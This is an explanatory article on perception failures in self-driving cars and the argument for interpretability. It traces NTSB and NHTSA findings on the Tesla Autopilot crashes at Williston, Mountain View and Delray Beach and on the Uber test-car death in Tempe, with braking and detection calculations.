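# Computer vision failures in self-driving cars: fatal crashes, their investigation, and the case for interpretability

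## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and the case for making that explainable

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software works from sensor data, and much of what it extracts from that data comes from computer vision programs, which find and identify things in images. Today these programs are mostly neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of internal numbers called parameters. Engineers do not set the parameters by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs match the right answers.

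A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. When it fails, the car may drive into something that an attentive person would have seen, and people have died that way. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and a 2018 Uber test car crash in Tempe, Arizona, as cases where a perception failure escalated because the driver was unaware of the hazard.

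### Who is driving

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) summarises the six levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within a limited area, and at Level 5 it would need none anywhere.

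Responsibility for driving changes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system assists a human driver, who must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, what engineers call an automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is engaged, within an operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its makers designed it). Test cars are harder to classify. Uber intended its car to drive itself along mapped routes but put a human operator in the seat to supervise.

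Two US agencies produce most of the public record on self-driving car crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and issues recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls, so after the Tempe crash the NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA's acting administrator with its recommendations.

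### From sensor to brake

Uber's car is a good example because the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash describes the car's design stage by stage. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar.

A camera records colour and texture, so it can read traffic lights and signs. A single image does not give distance directly, and a camera's useful range depends on object size and visibility. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures range and speed well even in bad weather (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Lidar times the echo of laser pulses. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Uber car describes this time-of-flight principle, in which the distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two, so an echo after 0.4 millionths of a second means an object 60 metres away. Uber's lidar had a range of just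 over 100 metres in every direction. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, the car covered 100 metres in five seconds.

The car has to do everything else within those few seconds. The software first detects an object by marking a patch of an image or a cluster of lidar points. It then assigns the object a type, of which Uber's system had four (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other"). A typical detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score. Kapse observes that the rest of the scene is lost at this point, even where it would have helped a later stage.

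Sensor fusion combines the camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of what is around the car. Uber's version ranked the sensors and favoured recent observations over older ones. Tracking links the detections of one object over time. The software needs this to work out the object's heading, because a single position doesn't show which way the object is moving.

The next step is path prediction. Uber's software generated several possible trajectories for each object, using the object's past positions and a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. If the software labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, it may therefore predict that the pedestrian will move along the lane instead of across it.

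The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own. If they cross, it changes the car's speed or heading, and the control software turns the new plan into steering and brake commands.

### One network in place of the chain

Engineers call this chain a modular design. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the current state of the art, with learned networks increasingly used inside individual modules. When a modular car does something wrong, engineers can look at what passed from one module to the next and find the stage that erred. The drawback is that an error in one module affects the modules after it, so a planner that works correctly will still plan for the wrong scene if it receives a wrong object list.

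The alternative is an end-to-end network, which maps sensor data straight to a path or to steering and braking commands. The idea dates back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle. According to Kapse, its network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through a layer of 29 units, and output a steering curvature. Training such a system on the final task avoids the losses at each hand-over between modules. But a pure end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects, so after a crash investigators might find only the input images and the output path, with no record of a mislabelled object.

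*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a compromise, "modular end-to-end" systems such as UniAD, which keep recognisable perception and planning parts but train them together. It says these systems ease the interpretability problem. Sources disagree about how far the industry has moved to end-to-end learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), which is mostly about mass-market cars with a human supervisor, presents it as already displacing modular pipelines. Ullrich and colleagues, who write about the path to full autonomy, still treat the modular design as standard. The disagreement is partly due to this difference in product.

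### Ways for perception to fail

Perception can go wrong in at least five ways, and they call for different remedies.

- The object is missing from the list altogether.
- The object is there with the wrong type, and so perhaps with the wrong predicted path.
- The position or speed is wrong, as when a stationary car appears in the list as moving with the traffic.
- The detection is correct but late. Uber's software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared. From 45 mph that means at least 29 metres to a standstill, even if full braking begins at once, so a perfect detection at 20 metres cannot prevent the collision.
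- The sensors cannot see, because of low sun or fog for example, and the software does not register this. Its output is an empty road where it ought to be a warning.

Wang and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for cases in which the system misses or mishandles a hazard without alerting the driver to take over. The car keeps driving smoothly, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

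In a planning error, by contrast, the object list is right but the car still does the wrong thing. Under one rule in Uber's software, if maximum permitted braking could not avoid a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Better perception would not have changed that rule. Perception and planning errors are not always easy to separate, though. Ullrich and colleagues compare a free lane beside a motorway jam with a free lane beside a school bus just after lessons end. A perception system would register both as empty space, but only the motorway lane is safe at full speed.

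Driver inattention is a separate problem, and an official finding of cause may rest on it alone. In Tempe, the software detected a pedestrian but never correctly recognised her. The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed failings at Uber as contributing factors. Counting probable causes alone therefore does not show how often perception has failed.

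### Why designers let some alarms pass

If a self-driving car braked whenever its software detected a possible obstacle, most of its emergency stops could be false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets a real hazard once per 10,000 km and its software raises a false alarm once per 1,000 km. Over 10,000 km, the car makes eleven emergency stops, and ten of them are unnecessary, even though the software catches every real hazard.

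In general, if hazards occur *h* times per kilometre, the software catches a share *r* of them, and false alarms occur *f* times per kilometre, then the justified share of emergency stops is

*hr* / (*hr* + *f*).

With the numbers above this is 1/11. When *h* is tiny, even a low rate of false alarms swamps it.

A car that brakes hard on a clear road may get hit from behind, so designers set a confidence threshold below which the car does not react. If a stricter threshold cut false stops tenfold but also made the car miss one real hazard in five, then over 100,000 km false stops would fall from 100 to 10, but the car would not react to two of the ten real hazards. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, designers need better perception or an additional source of evidence.

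Uber handled the problem with a delay it called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. At 45 mph, the car travels another 20 metres in that second. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they would cause.

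The delay made sense only if the operator was watching, and any strict threshold in a driver assistance system likewise makes sense only if the driver is watching. A car with nobody at the wheel has no human to step in.

### Logs, explanations and interpretability

Uber's car recorded when its software detected the pedestrian, which classifications and paths it assigned to her, and what the car planned and did. This event log is indispensable to an investigator, but it doesn't show how the network reached its outputs. For example, an entry such as "vehicle, left lane" doesn't show what in the lidar data led the network to classify her as a vehicle.

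An explanation is an account of one output. It may be a heat map over the image, a named concept or a sentence. Interpretability is a property of the model, the degree to which people can understand why it produces its outputs. The difference matters because an explanation can be wrong. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for systems simple enough that a reasonably experienced user can follow the causal process from input to output. They call a system "explainable" if it also outputs an explanation, and they warn that this explanation may not reflect the real causal chain. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it does. But usage is loose. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms in their 2021 survey, so a claim about one in this literature may be about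 the other.

### The argument for requiring interpretability

Reduced to its steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Learned perception makes errors, and some of them kill people.
2. Nobody can find these errors by reading the code, because the behaviour comes from trained parameters and not from written rules.
3. What people cannot understand, they cannot show to be safe or reliably repair.
4. Makers of self-driving cars should therefore have to make perception interpretable.

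Several surveys give reasons to make self-driving cars explainable. Atakishiyev and colleagues (2021) argue that accidents lead consumers and regulators to ask whether the car's own decision was the cause, and so to expect its operations to be explainable. *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception* (2022) makes the strongest claim about opacity, that a network with millions or billions of parameters is essentially unpredictable and that validation and verification become "impossible" for critical uses such as driving. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki and colleagues (2021) give a more modest reason, that no one can test a driving model in every situation it may meet, so explanation has to serve as a fallback.

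Kuznietsov and colleagues say that driving cannot rely fully on black boxes because these cannot currently be certified as safe. After a systematic review of the field, they call explainable AI "an essential tool" for purposes such as debugging and auditing, but concede that it does not by itself make a system trustworthy. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that earlier work valued explanations mainly for public trust, and argue that explanations can also make driving safer.

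If a network labels some pedestrians as vehicles, engineers can add pictures of such pedestrians to the training data and retrain the network to correct the error on those pictures. But if they never learn what triggered the error (the clothing, the bicycle, the street lighting), they do not know which similar cases the network still gets wrong. A defender of interpretability takes this as proof that engineers must look inside the network. A sceptic would answer that they should collect the similar cases and test them.

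The main reply to the case for explainability comes from sceptics, who accept that networks are opaque but argue that testing and redundancy matter more than understanding. Ullrich and colleagues say AI can be used in highly automated cars only if no errors occur at any time, or if a monitoring component detects them and prevents the catastrophe. Such a monitor can work even if nobody knows why the network erred. For example, a radar can trigger the brakes for a solid object ahead without classifying it.

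Some of the NTSB's findings on Tempe fit this view. The board expected a system still in development to have failures, and held that the risk depends on redundancies and other mitigation. It faulted Uber for switching off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Surveys that favour explanation also contain some support for the sceptic. Atakishiyev and colleagues repeat in 2024 a list, by Salay and others, of four safety problems with machine learning in cars: training runs that give different results on the same data, training data that leave out critical scenarios, error rates that may be unreliable, and lack of interpretability. Better data and tests bear directly on the first three.

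Redundancy also has limits. A backup that uses the same camera fails in the same glare, and one with its own sensor has its own false alarms, so its designers face the threshold problem again. Testing is limited because the situations that matter are rare. Whether the case for interpretability is stronger than the case for redundancy and testing depends largely on whether a second sensor or a simple braking rule would have caught the error in time, and whether anyone who knew the reason for the error could have removed it before the crash. Crash records can sometimes provide this information.

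## Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2019: two crossing trucks and a lane divider

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a group of driver assistance features. The two main ones are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. Between 2016 and 2019, three drivers using Autopilot died in crashes that the NTSB investigated. Two of the cars drove under trailers that were crossing the road. The third steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier.

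### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes clear weather, with the sun high and behind the car. A witness said glare was not a problem. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

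The car's log contains no sign that the software detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car, the forward collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. The driver did not brake or steer either. His last input was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Investigators could not determine why he wasn't watching the road.

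The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The NTSB put the perception failure in a separate finding rather than in the probable cause, stating that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

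### Why the software could miss a trailer

The collision warning and emergency braking relied on a camera and a radar. Tesla designed these systems to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, which a camera normally sees from behind. A crossing trailer looks like a long flat wall with wheels far apart and a gap underneath, and a classifier built for rear views may not recognise it as a vehicle. At Williston the trailer's body was high enough to pass over the car's bonnet, which was about 0.9 metres high at its rear edge, so much of the space directly ahead of the bumper was empty.

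Radar has a different problem with crossing traffic. It measures speed along its line of sight, and a truck crossing at nearly a right angle has almost no speed in that direction. The car therefore closes on the truck at about its own speed, as it would on a road sign or a bridge, and designers often discount such echoes to avoid false braking. This is only a possible explanation for the Williston crash, because the NTSB's report does not describe what the radar returned.

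The cruise control could also brake for objects that the camera detected but could not classify as vehicles, but only if the radar detected them too. This rule reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, and their errors are independent. Both sensors then detect 81% of real obstacles (0.9 × 0.9) and both raise a false alarm in 0.01% of clear scenes. False alarms fall a hundredfold, but the share of missed obstacles rises from 10% to 19%. The share of misses would be higher still for an object that is hard for both sensors to detect, such as the side of a trailer.

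Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA (2017) investigated a possible defect in 43,781 Teslas between June 2016 and January 2017. As the NTSB recounts, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA found no defect, because the systems had performed as designed.

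But "not designed to" describes the limits of the system and does not explain what happened inside it. At least three explanations fit the evidence, and each would need a different repair:

- The camera software registered nothing, in which case it needed training on trailers seen from the side.
- The camera software registered something it could not classify, and the radar did not confirm it. The repair would then be to the radar processing or the agreement rule.
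- Both sensors responded, but the software placed the object outside the car's path, for example overhead. That would be an error of position.

The log has no entry for a detected object, but the software might have discarded a weak response early without logging it. Camera images might have helped show whether this happened, but the ones investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. Tesla supplied 53 recorded variables, which investigators could retrieve and interpret only with Tesla's software.

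### Mountain View, California, March 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car south on US-101 in Mountain View at about 65 mph. Ahead, an exit lane branched off to the left. A gore, a paved triangle not meant for traffic, separated the exit lane from the Tesla's lane and widened until it reached a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the approach from the car's log.

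When the car was 5.9 seconds and about 170 metres from the barrier, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore. It was no longer following another vehicle, so the cruise control began to accelerate the car from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver took no action. The car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital.

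Autosteer finds lane markings in the camera image and predicts where the lane goes. The line between the Tesla's lane and the gore was faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software may have briefly lost its prediction of the lane or picked up the clearer line on the far side. If it took the far line for the left edge of its own lane, the lane would have seemed to widen to the left, and a system designed to keep the car centred would steer left. Once inside the gore, the car had a white line on each side, as in a real lane. If the gore widened evenly, it was as wide as an ordinary lane about 60 metres before the barrier.

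The NTSB concluded that the vision software had failed to predict the lane correctly but could not determine exactly why. The sun was 6 degrees to the left of the car's heading and 26 degrees above the horizon. Investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could see the lines, but could not determine how the light had affected the camera.

The cruise control then responded correctly, but to the wrong lane. Nothing else in the car caught the mistake, because Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect crash cushions. NHTSA did not require it to do so, and the agency's tests used only vehicle-shaped targets at speeds up to 45 mph.

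The driver had seen this error before. Logs from 27 February and 19 March show Autosteer turning left in what appears to be the same area, and the driver correcting it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median "again". He could predict the error without knowing how the network worked internally. In principle Tesla could have found it by counting driver corrections at each location, although the logs examined contained no GPS positions, so investigators had to infer the location from his commuting routine. An explanation of the error would have been more useful for finding other junctions where the same thing might happen.

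Even so, he was probably playing a game on his phone when he crashed. The game was open in the foreground, and the phone's data use was consistent with play. Autosteer detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds before the crash. At that speed, behind another car, Autosteer allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning.

The NTSB's probable cause had two parts. Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations", and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on the system. Unlike the Williston finding, this one includes an error by the car's software. The board also criticised California for not repairing the crash cushion, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. That car's driver survived, and the board concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived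 too if the state had repaired the cushion.

In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers to put their hands on the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether this or Tesla's other software changes would have prevented the crash.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, shortly before sunrise, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 68 mph in a 55 mph zone in Delray Beach. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping and started across the road. As at Williston, the car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and its driver died. The NTSB says that neither Autopilot nor the collision avoidance system classified the truck as a hazard, slowed the car or gave a warning. The Tesla driver took no evasive action.

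This time, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla provided images from several cameras, including forward video that investigators used to estimate the truck's speed at 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. If the truck was about as long as the one at Williston, its front had crossed the car's path nearly three seconds earlier, when the car was about 85 metres away. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop from 68 mph, so prompt recognition of the truck might have narrowly prevented the collision.

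The NTSB again found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It also named three contributing factors: Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving; Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used; and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

The two crashes happened in very different light and involved different models, so the bright afternoon at Williston is unlikely to explain both. In each crash, the car approached a trailer from the side. NHTSA's findings of January 2017 were enough to predict that crossing trucks would remain dangerous. NHTSA reached those findings through a survey of manufacturers and a track test, without needing to look inside a network.

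Tesla responded to the Williston crash with a software update in September 2016 that shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and locked them out of Autosteer after three warnings. These changes were meant to keep drivers attentive. Nobody had published how the software missed the first trailer, so outsiders could not tell whether Tesla had also fixed that fault.

A published explanation would have given them something specific to check, as would a standard test with a crossing trailer, but there was no such test. Earlier NHTSA research on automatic braking had been unable to validate tests for the two types of collision most like the Williston crash. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to add cross-traffic vehicle shapes and roadside safety hardware to its collision avoidance tests. The Delray Beach crash is therefore better evidence for wider testing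 than for interpretability, though the missing explanation made Tesla's progress harder to judge.

### Who decides where Autopilot may be used

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. The highways at Williston and Delray Beach both had crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use Autopilot on almost any road with visible lane markings. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. Five replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not formally reply.

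During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. This position follows from the definition of Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise the system at all times. The Mountain View driver had been told to keep his hands on the wheel, and he knew of the fault.

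The NTSB answered that making drivers formally responsible does not make them attentive. People are poor at watching an automated system for long periods, and a system that usually works makes them complacent. Torque on the steering wheel is a weak test of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The board wrote that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system". In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury later considered how far Tesla shares responsibility for a driver's inattention.

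The board has the stronger argument on prevention, because Tesla could predict the misuse and could have used the map data and GPS that already identified the type of road to restrict it. But a restriction to limited-access roads would have covered only two of the three crashes. The Mountain View crash happened on US-101, a freeway of the kind Autopilot was intended for, although Tesla did warn against using it where lane markings were faded. With Autopilot off at Delray Beach, the driver would have had to steer and might have paid more attention, but the car still would not have had emergency braking that recognised trailers.

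NHTSA declined to develop a method for checking such restrictions. It told the NTSB it would use its enforcement powers if it identified a trend of safety defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it waited for problems to occur.

### Emergency vehicles and the 2023 recall

A January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, was an early example of another pattern, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. A Model S was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. With the lane ahead apparently clear, the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. The NTSB reports that the collision warning came about half a second before impact and that automatic braking did not activate. The driver reported no injuries.

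After more Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021 and expanded it in June 2022 as EA22-002. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, it found that the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Fourteen people died in those 211. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

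In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States (recall 23V-838), although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. Like the changes after Williston, it addressed the driver's attention, not the detection of obstacles. NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and opened a follow-up query, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and allowed them to reverse it.

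## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected but never recognised

After the Tesla crashes, investigators could only guess how the software had interpreted the trailer or the barrier. In Tempe, Uber gave them the test car's log and a playback of its sensor data, so they could trace how the software interpreted the pedestrian from one fraction of a second to the next.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, a divided road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The road was dry and had working street lights.

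### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and 3 metres out from the kerb of the central median. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software tracked her until the crash but kept changing its label for her. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

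| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
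| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths put Herzberg in front of the car, so the software did not brake for her. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right.

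The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* states that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally during this time, with no faults or diagnostic messages.

### How each new label erased her movement

The NTSB's Vehicle Automation Report describes three rules that made Uber's path prediction, which relied on past positions and typical goals, fail for Herzberg.

- When an object's label changed, the software no longer used its earlier positions to predict its path. Each change therefore turned Herzberg into a new object with no known movement.
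- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, using their observed speed, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

When a label lasted for two observations in a row, the goal assigned to it made the prediction wrong. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had a short history for a "vehicle" in a traffic lane and predicted that it would drive along that lane. It made the same prediction for the "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds.

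The software would have done better with a much simpler method, extending a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, according to the NTSB, she had just entered the left through lane, which the road's dimensions place about 6 metres from the kerb. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb at the time of impact, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. This method would therefore have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, without classifying the object as a person, a bicycle or anything else. The software's own position estimates may have been noisier than these figures, but the predicted position was more than a metre inside either edge of the lane.

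Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software had no crossing goal to assign to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

### The braking rules

The software located Herzberg in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and calculated that the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had capped the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and limited its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, longer than the time left before impact.

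If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began the one-second action suppression. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits, so under Uber's rules it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the alert came when the suppression began, but the NTSB's final report states that the operator received no alert at that point.

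The car did slow from 43.2 to 39 mph in those 1.2 seconds, but it was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction. The log doesn't show whether the planned slowdown had begun.

How much could braking have achieved? The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. To stop in distance *d* from speed *v*, a car must decelerate at

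*v*² / 2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

This is more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed but less than the 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could reach on that road. With instant, full braking, the car could have stopped just in time.

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the first instant, it would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 metres per second (17 mph). If the braking had built up more slowly, as Uber's rules required, the car would have lost only 3.8 metres per second before it reached her. The last column of the table compares the car's kinetic energy at impact, which rises with the square of speed.

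| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Energy relative to the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 20% |
| Build-up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | 23 mph | 36% |
| Build-up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | 35 mph | 79% |
| What happened | 39 mph | 100% |

These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly, that braking builds up from zero, and that Herzberg is at the same spot when the car arrives. Assuming instead that the car would have covered the last 1.2 seconds at a steady 43 mph gives 15 mph for immediate braking and 34 mph for the slow build-up. If the build-up starts from the mild deceleration already under way, about 1 m/s², the 35 mph estimate drops to about 31 mph.

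The assumption about Herzberg's position probably understates how much immediate braking would have helped. A car braking at 7 m/s² would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving her time to walk about another 0.7 metres. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, and she was walking in that direction, so she might have got clear or almost clear.

Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little by itself. Even if Uber had also let the car brake to soften a crash, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system that still produced false alarms. It objected to combining this with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they reduced the car's protection.

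An earlier prediction would have helped far more. From 44.6 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, so it could have stopped by braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. If it had predicted then that she would cross, the situation wouldn't have counted as an emergency and the software wouldn't have delayed braking.

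### The brakes that Uber had switched off

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running these features alongside Uber's system: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The NTSB reports that the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

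Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from Uber's software waiting after it recognised the emergency, whereas Volvo's system would have braked at once.

The result needs some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the Uber car. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

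Uber also resolved the technical conflict before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on how to prioritise the braking commands, so that Volvo's system could stay on.

### The operator, the company and the prosecution

Uber's design relied on Vasquez to deal with emergencies. Video from inside the car shows that, while it was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final time, she looked down six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

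An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could still have stopped. The car's video is misleading because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the footage suggests. In a police re-enactment, an officer approaching at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

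The board found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

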